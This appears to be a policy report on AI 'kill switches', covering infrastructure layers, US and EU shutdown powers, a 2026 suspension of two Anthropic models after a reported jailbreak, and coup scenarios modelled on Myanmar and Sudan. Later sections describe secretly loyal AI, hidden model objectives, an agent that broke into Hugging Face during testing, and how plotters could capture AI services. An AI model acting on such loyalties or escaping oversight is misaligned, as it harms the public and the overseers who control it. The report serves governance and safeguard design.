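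In Myanmar, SpaceX did disable Starlink terminals. Criminal groups near the Thai border run large compounds, known as scam centres, where workers, many of them under duress, defraud people online. After Thailand cut its internet connections to the border area in February 2025, these centres relied more heavily on Starlink, which had no licence in Myanmar. In October the army raided one of the best-known compounds, KK Park, and reported seizing 30 Starlink terminals. Days later, SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres, which it could do from abroad without sending anyone into the compounds.

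SpaceX's description suggests that it selected the terminals at least partly by location. If so, some may have belonged to neighbours with no connection to fraud. The benefit was still considerable because the scam centres had been robbing people in many countries and holding some of their workers captive. But SpaceX made the decision itself, and it could cut off a clinic or a resistance group's headquarters in the same way.

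Nobody in Sudan or Myanmar has much leverage over that control. Soldiers could threaten Telenor's employees in Yangon, and a Khartoum judge could order the detention of Zain's chief executive, but neither could reach SpaceX's engineers and managers. The American government has more leverage, because SpaceX must obey its laws and sells services to it. Lanfranchi and colleagues point to Ukraine, where the United States paid for part of the Starlink service. Even there, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, reportedly refused to let Ukrainian forces use Starlink for an attack in Crimea.

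## Who can switch off AI systems today?

Most people reach the strongest AI models through an account with the company that runs them, much as Starlink's customers depend on SpaceX. That company can remotely cut off one user or all of them. Power suppliers, data-centre owners and cloud companies can also stop a model, though mostly less selectively. Governments own little of this equipment but can give orders to the firms that do. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to turn off its two newest models worldwide within hours. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, and a customer's lawsuit against it ended without a ruling.

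### The layers of an AI service

A large AI model runs on specialised chips in a data centre. When someone types a question, an app sends it over the internet to the data centre, where machines compute an answer from the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and send it back. Businesses connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Many developers rent their machines from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

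An AI infrastructure switch is any control that can stop, restrict or redirect an AI system, and every layer of the infrastructure has at least one. The speeds in the table are rough estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Layer | Who can act | How fast | What stops | Can it single out users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| electrical power | utility, grid operator, site owner | seconds, but a day or more if generators keep running | every machine on the site | no |
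| data-centre building | owner, or anyone who gets in | minutes to hours | the whole site or some racks | barely |
| cloud control software | cloud provider | minutes | one customer's machines and files | by customer |
| model weights | whoever holds the copy | minutes | that copy | no |
| developer's service and accounts | developer | minutes | an account, a country, a model or everything | yes |
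| network | internet providers | minutes to hours | access from one place | by region or subscriber |

A data centre can keep running after its mains power is cut. Batteries power the machines until diesel generators start, and the fuel on site commonly lasts a day or more. To stop everything immediately, somebody has to turn off the generators as well, as the RSF reportedly did at Zain's database in Jabra. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires most new customers drawing 75 megawatts or more to install equipment for disconnecting them when the grid runs short of power. The law is meant to protect the grid, and a data centre with generators could keep working through such a disconnection.

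Anyone inside a data center can pull out cables, but an intruder is unlikely to know which machines serve which users. Developers can also spread a popular model over several sites. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through its own apps and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so losing one site would probably slow the service rather than end it.

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account without touching the hardware, through the same control software that customers use to start machines and store files. Other customers' machines keep running. If the suspended customer is an AI developer, everyone who uses its model on those machines loses access. The provider usually can't single out individual users of the developer's app, because the developer keeps those accounts in its own systems.

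The developer has the most precise control. It can refuse requests from a person, a company or a country, or withdraw one model and leave the others running. It can also stop training a new model while customers keep using the old ones. Anthropic can also act on a single request. Its Fable 5 model has classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests for signs of hacking. When they block a request, an older model answers it instead and the user receives a notice. But a developer can select users only by what it knows about them, and this limit mattered in June.

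Internet providers can block an AI service's addresses or disconnect a region, using the methods operators used in Myanmar and Sudan. Local users then can't reach models hosted elsewhere, though a VPN may get them around a block on a single service. Users in other countries are unaffected, and a model stored on a local machine keeps working.

### Copies of open-weight models

Claude's customers never receive its weights, but developers of open-weight models publish theirs for download. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that weights "allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy". Running that copy requires no account or contact with the developer. The developer can take the file off its website and stop issuing new versions, but it can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

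The largest open-weight models need servers with several expensive chips, and many users rent these servers from cloud providers, which can cut off their access. A government could therefore stop some copies by ordering each host to shut them down, but it would have to find them first. An order to the developer would not stop them. California's legislature accepted this limit in 2024 when it passed Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies.

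### Two disputes with armies

In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the reviewers had relied on the company's own business records without reading the customer's files.

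Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions and went on providing cybersecurity services to Israel. It could have disabled the subscriptions in minutes, but it took seven weeks to decide. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre soon after the first article, so the withdrawal probably caused the unit more inconvenience than loss of data.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), governments generally reserve this label for firms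 tied to foreign adversaries, and Hegseth was reportedly the first official to apply it publicly to an American company. The label keeps a supplier out of the military's supply chain without switching any system off, and it gives other suppliers a reason to accept the military's terms.

Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk designation in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California found the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that the judge saw it as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism during contract negotiations. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in the narrower suit. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that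 the panel thought national security concerns justified excluding Claude. The panel was not reviewing the California judgment and did not overturn it. As reported, neither ruling required Anthropic to supply a model without its limits.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations received it, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could access either model, but it did not order a shutdown.

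Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models were not affected. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the suspension extended to partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock. The government's order was selective on paper, but it caused a worldwide shutdown of both models. If Anthropic had recorded its customers' nationality, most Americans could have kept using Fable 5.

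The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and said less capable models could find them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could do the same.

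Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government published no comparable evidence. The models Anthropic tested included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. If the test was sound, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign hackers, who could have run Kimi on their own machines.

The government reopened access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the exemption covered a list of specific organisations. For a few days the department was deciding by name who could use a commercial product. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18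 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 users regained access on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, restricted a launch without receiving such an order. In late June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". The government's letter had just taken Anthropic's best model off the market, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

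### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence, without having to publish a rule or invite comments first. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying these grounds to foreigners of every nationality.

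The bigger difficulty is that both provisions concern exports. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The same rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

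BIS had also taken the opposite position on cloud software, saying in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

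The government has two plausible replies. Foreign developers can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access may in effect give away some of the technology. Rozenshtein adds that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom work directly with the weights.

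Commerce's order probably exceeded its powers as applied to ordinary users, but no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that the company withdrew the case once the order was lifted. Sudan's one-day shutdowns in 2022 also ended before a court could review them.

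There was little internal check on the order either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed it or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Duncan (2026) reported for the Washington Post that members of both parties had asked whether other AI companies should expect the same treatment. Nothing since then would prevent Commerce from sending another developer a similar letter.

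### Older emergency powers

American presidents also have emergency powers that Congress wrote long before anyone ran a business on AI.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in US law to a power to shut down telecommunications. Once the president proclaims a state or threat of war, it allows him to "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication", or to have a government department take it over with compensation to the owner. The threshold for radio is lower and includes a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". The section covers communication equipment, so a president could try to use it on the cables and routers between users and a model, though closing the cables would also stop all other traffic on them. It is untested whether the section extends to the computers inside a data centre that generate answers.

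The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to commandeering computing power than to switching it off. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and to allocate materials, services and facilities for that purpose. A government order for a large share of a cloud provider's chips could displace other customers without a shutdown order. It is less clear whether the act could make a developer remove a model's safeguards, since the developer would have to supply a product it does not offer. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

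The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The Treasury already uses it to prohibit some cloud services to Russia. A president could use it to cut off an AI model's foreign customers, but it is poorly suited to stopping Americans from using an American service. The Berman Amendment also bars its use against "informational materials", and a developer could argue that this exception covers a model's answers.

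In November 2026 the government extended its chip controls to the renting of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The licence applies to the hardware, so the rule, unlike the June letter, does not depend on treating remote use as an export. BIS can refuse to let a data centre receive more chips, but the rule doesn't give officials a way to turn off those already installed. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had put model weights on the control list. BIS had announced the repeal in May 2025 and never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

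### The European Commission's power

The European Union has a written procedure for removing a model from its market. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

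The Commission can act if a provider has broken its obligations or if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. It may first open a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. This process is slower and more predictable than an "is informed" letter. It also depends on the developer, which would have to block European accounts itself. For an open-weight model, a recall could remove the file from websites in Europe, but not from the machines of people who had already downloaded it.

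### Bills in the US Congress

In the United States, a dedicated federal power to shut down AI systems was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Disobeying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

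The bill is narrower than its name suggests. It would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, when an operator offers the system to others, only if the system earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic suspended it, so it would have fallen short of the revenue threshold if the bill counts each model separately.

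Two days before Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach either. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, and the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to third parties.

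A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Commerce Department acted without a legal standard in June, and this bill would give it one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner. Lieu wanted his own bill passed before the new Congress met in January 2027, when bills that have not passed lapse and have to be reintroduced.

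## Who would control those AI switches in a seizure of power?

Control of the switches would depend mainly on where the AI company's headquarters and key staff were. Soldiers who seized a data centre could stop its machines, but they probably couldn't make a model work for them without the developer's credentials, which would be easiest to get in the developer's home country. The armies of Myanmar and Sudan could take power with the public internet off, but plotters who relied on AI would have to keep it running for themselves while denying it to their opponents. Most proposed AI safeguards had some counterpart in 2021. Those counterparts delayed the armies or gave people more reason to disobey them, but they didn't stop either coup.

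### How AI could help someone take power

The fullest treatment of the subject is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI systems better than the top human experts could remove this check.

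An army or a government could replace people with AI systems that openly obey one leader. A president who is also commander-in-chief might insist that military robots follow his orders. If war seemed close and the army wanted the robots quickly, developers might train them to obey both the president and the law without specifying which took priority. If the robots were trained to obey whoever held an office, a usurper who took that office would inherit them, just as Myanmar's army inherited a telecommunications law and a police monitoring team that the elected government had used.

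The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design later systems with the same loyalty, and an army might eventually buy some. Forethought points out that researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, though this deception is still basic and easy to discover. Later work, such as *AI Integrity* (2026), covers defences against secret loyalties.

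The remaining danger is that a few people could have far stronger AI than everyone else for designing weapons, hacking or planning. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker. Forethought assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, which nobody has shown.

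All three dangers depend on AI much more capable than anything available when the report came out in April 2025. Of the three, hacking has since come closest to that level. Forethought recommended giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 roughly followed that pattern. But a restricted release also concentrates access, which gives whoever chooses the approved users some of the power the restriction was meant to contain.

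One of the report's scenarios closely resembles an ordinary coup. Most officers in an army have come to rely on the same AI system for advice. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This is the tactic Singh calls "making a fact", with an AI adviser in place of the state broadcaster. It would work only while the officers could reach the adviser, so these plotters could not begin by cutting the network.

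*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes an article Gunitsky wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. It argues that autocrats tend to pick loyal subordinates over capable ones, because a capable general is also the person best placed to overthrow them, and that their states are badly run as a result. AI might let them replace subordinates or watch them more closely, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending or meetings. Monitoring is the nearer prospect because it needs no robots. It would also make it harder for an engineer at a network operator or an AI company to deliberately carry out an order slowly.

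Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI could overthrow governments by military force, and would prefer that policymakers focus on the nearer dangers of poorly controlled AI in armies. This only partly answers Forethought's scenario, in which the plotters are human and may already command soldiers. The events of 2021 do support some of Steckler's doubt, because both armies used force they already had to take control of the networks, and no one gained an army by controlling a network.

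None of these writers appears to draw on Myanmar or Sudan. Forethought cites small coups to argue that a few soldiers can succeed if the rest of the army does not intervene. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in the 1960s; in Dahomey (now Benin), 60 were enough in 1967; and in Ghana, ten carried out the coup of 1981. Gabon is a poor example, because French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 1973 coup in Chile, where the army overthrew Salvador Allende six months after his coalition raised its share of the vote to 44%. It suggests that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, might coordinate a similar coup remotely. Any lesson for AI from the 2021 shutdowns, including the example and the tests below, is therefore inference.

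### Denying AI to everyone else

The public internet is useful to a junta, but a junta can govern without it. Burhan did so for more than three weeks with mobile data off, and although the shutdown was expensive, his soldiers could still receive orders. Plotters who used AI to find opponents in intercepted messages, or to direct their forces, would lose that ability if they shut the AI down. They would probably deny access selectively, as in Sudan's local-only service and Myanmar's whitelist, rather than repeat the total shutdowns of the coups' first mornings.

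How much the plotters would need a live AI service depends on what they used it for. If they used it only for planning, they could finish before the coup and then cut any connection they liked. Drones that carry their own small models would also keep flying if a distant data centre failed. The plotters would need a live service most for surveillance, propaganda and advice, which continue for as long as the new rulers have opponents.

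With AI, selective denial would mostly happen in the developer's account system. The company could suspend the accounts of opposition parties, newspapers and judges while police and ministries kept theirs. Less obviously, it could slow down service for some customers or give them a weaker model. Fable 5's users receive a notice when an older model answers them, but a company under orders could leave it out. Outsiders detected the 2021 shutdowns from missing routes and traffic. Here both would look normal, so users would have to compare their answers with those of people the company had not singled out.

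Control of electrical power or data-centre buildings is nearly useless to plotters who want to cut off other people's AI but keep their own, because a shutdown would stop everyone's. It may be more useful to their opponents. A grid engineer could disable a surveillance system without a password by disconnecting the right data centre, though clinics and companies using the same machines would also lose service.

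The argument fails if the plotters have their own model on separate machines. They could then shut down the public services completely without losing their own access to AI. Sudan's army and the RSF were in this position during the February 2024 blackout, because each had its own communications network. An army that runs AI on its own servers for good military reasons would have the same advantage in a coup.

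### The same coup in three countries

Suppose officers stage the same coup in three countries, arresting the prime minister in each. They want the police to keep an AI system that sorts intercepted messages, and they want the opposition, the courts and the press to lose their AI systems. The first country only uses AI hosted abroad, the second has data centres owned by a foreign developer, and the third has the headquarters of a leading developer. The table gives the likely result in each country. The results would vary with each company's security arrangements, many of which are not public.

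| | AI hosted abroad | A foreign firm's data centres | A developer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| soldiers in the building | control of local networks, to cut or filter access | the means to stop the site, and the chips | offices, staff and perhaps computers already logged in |
| an emergency order | obedience from local operators | obedience from the local subsidiary, and data stored in the country | an order that binds the developer itself |
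| pressure on staff | passwords of ministries and other local customers | help with running the building, and leverage over headquarters | the developer's credentials and people who can use them |
| what stays out of reach | the developer's controls | readable weights and the account system | machines abroad and lasting cooperation |

In the first country, the officers can deny AI to their opponents fairly easily. Soldiers take over the operators' sites, and the ministry has the operators block the developer's addresses for everyone except approved users. Engineers can make exceptions for single subscribers, as they did when they reconnected eight numbers in Khartoum. Some opponents will get around the block with a VPN or a satellite dish.

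Keeping the police system running is less certain, because it depends on an account with a foreign company. Interior ministry officials would probably hand over their passwords, and the account would keep working with no obvious sign that a new government was using it. The company could close the account in minutes, much as SpaceX remotely disabled Starlink terminals near Myanmar's scam centres. But it would first have to decide who its lawful customer was, which can take weeks. The officers could switch to an open-weight model if they had suitable chips and people to run it. Myanmar's army might not have managed this, since it struggled to recruit engineers even for a filtering system.

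In the second country, soldiers could take the data centre. They could then stop service, or threaten to, for everyone who depended on the site, including customers abroad. Using the model would be much harder, because the company can keep the weights encrypted on disk and store the key in another country. The machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so their memory may hold a readable copy, but it disappears when they lose power. Soldiers who cut cables at random, as they did in Yangon, could cut the power and erase that copy. Skilled attackers might copy the weights from a running machine, but they would have to do so before the developer cancelled the site's credentials and sent its customers elsewhere.

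The chips would still be valuable because the officers could wipe the machines and install an open-weight model, if the hardware allowed it. At first, the officers might gain more from an emergency order than from using soldiers, because the order could require the local subsidiary to supply customer data or reserve computing power for the police.

The technicians at the site replace broken parts and look after power and cooling, which they can do without access to the weights. An army therefore could not get the encryption key directly by threatening them, but the threats might persuade managers abroad to cooperate. Telenor's managers in Norway were safe, but they still had to consider the danger to employees in Yangon. An AI developer with staff within an army's reach would face the same problem, even if it kept the key in another country.

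The officers in the third country would need soldiers least. A letter was enough to make Anthropic turn off two models worldwide in June 2026. Ordering a company to serve the police and cut off the opposition would be more extreme, and managers might refuse or go to court. But the order would go directly to the people who control the accounts, and the government could arrest them if they refused.

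Even there, the officers could not seize everything. A developer's headquarters seldom contains its main data centres, and if some of them are abroad, another government could order their owners to disconnect them. Running a large AI service also takes continual work by people who understand it, and they can resign or work slowly and blame technical faults. Forethought's argument about replacing workers is most relevant here, because if AI did most of a company's engineering, the officers would need only the few people who gave it instructions.

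A plotter who already ran an AI company would not need soldiers or an emergency order to control its systems. Forethought thinks leaders inside AI companies are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems. The state could guard against them by cutting off electricity or seizing a building, but it would be slow to act if nobody knew a coup was under way.

### Would the safeguards have worked in 2021?

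Forethought proposes rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of power over AI. None of its candidate rules covers who may switch a system off. But several of its proposals resemble arrangements that Myanmar or Sudan had at the time of their coups, and others are familiar from telecommunications.

Having several operators delayed the shutdowns by a few hours at most, because the armies had enough soldiers to visit each company's buildings. Separate companies may also depend on the same place, as Sudan's operators depended on Khartoum. AI developers that rent from the same few cloud providers have a similar weakness.

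Having more AI providers would help the opposition, which needs only one company that refuses to cut it off, but it could also help the plotters. If one developer refuses to serve them, they may simply find a competitor that agrees. Forethought also wants several suppliers so that independent AI systems could check one another for hidden loyalties, though nothing that happened in 2021 tests that idea.

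Foreign ownership did little to prevent the shutdowns, though it made Telenor reluctant to activate the interception system. A foreign AI developer is better placed to refuse a junta's orders than Telenor was, because Telenor's masts, equipment and customer records were all in Myanmar, whereas an AI company can serve a country from abroad and keep its credentials outside that country. But the customers then depend on the company's home government, which may have its own reasons for cutting them off or for supporting the coup.

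Telenor published the orders it received for only two weeks, then stopped because it feared for its staff. Publishing from Oslo would not have solved this, since the army could still have punished employees in Yangon. Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert several independent bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup. If the alerts were automatic, employees would not have to decide whether to send them, but the army could still punish employees for installing the system or order them to remove it.

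Court review came too late to affect the coup itself, since Burhan was firmly in control by the time of the first ruling in Khartoum. The case also exposed a problem with Forethought's rule that AI systems should follow the law. A model trained to obey the law would have had to choose between the judge's order to restore service and the regulator's order to keep it off. Forethought itself asks what an AI system should do when "different authorities disagree about what's legal". Training the model to prefer a court might have worked in Sudan, but it would fail in a country where the plotters had replaced the judges.

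Personal liability has the best record of these safeguards, if Sudan's internet came back because a judge ordered the detention of three company heads. That judge could at least expect the police to consider his order. A court could not expect this if the country's rulers controlled the police, and those rulers could threaten executives with worse than detention. Liability in another country may last longer, but enforcement can be slow. Norwegian police searched Telenor's offices more than five years after Myanmar's coup. The prospect of a trial might influence an executive who had weeks to think about a request for data, but it would matter less on the first night of a coup.

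Neither country had a strong rule requiring more than one party to approve a shutdown. Myanmar's ministry needed the government's approval, and Sudan's regulator answered to a council that included civilians, but this division of authority ended once one side detained the others.

Forethought wants stronger versions of the rule. Orders to military AI might have to pass through several officials, perhaps with a veto for judges, and nobody could use a model without its safeguards unless several people agreed. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting control among *n* people so that any *k* of them can act together. Plotters would have to coerce *k* people to use the system, but they could block everyone else by detaining *n* − *k* + 1. If any three of five people can act, the plotters need three in either case. If four must agree, they need four to use the system but only two to disable it.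 Raising the threshold therefore makes misuse harder and sabotage easier, which is probably worthwhile for a system that plotters want to use. Splitting control would work much better if the five lived in different countries, because soldiers could detain five people in the same building in a single morning.

Forethought also expects contracts to help, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But a government that has just detained the prime minister may ignore those terms, so a contract would restrain it only if the supplier could enforce it from abroad by stopping the service.

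The events of 2021 provide no evidence about defences against secret loyalties, because no operator's equipment had goals of its own. The best evidence Forethought cites is an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor who could only chat with a company's model would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty.

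### Speed in a real emergency

Dispersing authority over the switches could be dangerous if an AI system got out of control. When an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the people responding had good reason to want it stopped immediately. If three officials in three countries had to agree first, the agent could do serious damage before they had all been reached and had read the evidence. Forethought opposes concentrating AI development in one project unless other risks make it necessary, but accepts that doing so could reduce racing between companies and better protect the weights from foreign spies.

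Part of the answer is to treat stopping a system differently from using or restarting it. Several people could each have the power to stop a dangerous model alone, while redirecting it or choosing who gets it back would require wide agreement. Abusing the stop button would then do little for plotters who needed the model themselves. Anthropic's case suggests that the choice of who regains access deserves more protection than it gets. After the company had stopped both models, the government chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 again. In a coup, such a list could include the police and leave out the opposition.

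A stop power that one person can use is still open to abuse. Plotters with their own model might want everyone else's turned off, and even a short stop could be enough to help them. If each stop expired unless others confirmed it, one person could not repeat Sudan's long shutdown of 2021, but could still repeat its one-day cuts of 2022. That risk may be worth accepting for the most dangerous systems, where a delay in stopping them could be worse than a day without service. It is harder to justify for ordinary chatbots. No such switch would stop copies of open-weight models running on other people's machines.

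### Fragile states and major powers

Myanmar and Sudan may offer limited lessons for a country with strong courts and an army that has never attempted a coup. Both had spent decades under military rule, and their armies had overthrown governments before. Forethought notes that coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI companies also have far more money and better lawyers than MTN's Sudanese subsidiary.

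The two coups are useful evidence of how companies respond to orders from someone with armed men or legal authority. Companies that disliked the orders generally carried them out, and objected later if at all. The coups provide almost no evidence of how likely a coup is in the United States or any other major power. Anthropic also complied first in June 2026, in a country with working courts and with no soldiers involved. But in its dispute with the Pentagon, the company refused to drop its limits on military use and won one of its two court cases. A court could make a difference in a slow contract dispute, but it would have far less time to act in a coup.

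People in a major power may also lack a protection that Telenor's customers had. Telenor's headquarters and home courts were in Norway, beyond the generals' reach, whereas a developer based in the country where the coup takes place has its senior managers and most of its credentials there. If the plotters won, its customers could not appeal to a home government or courts outside the plotters' control.
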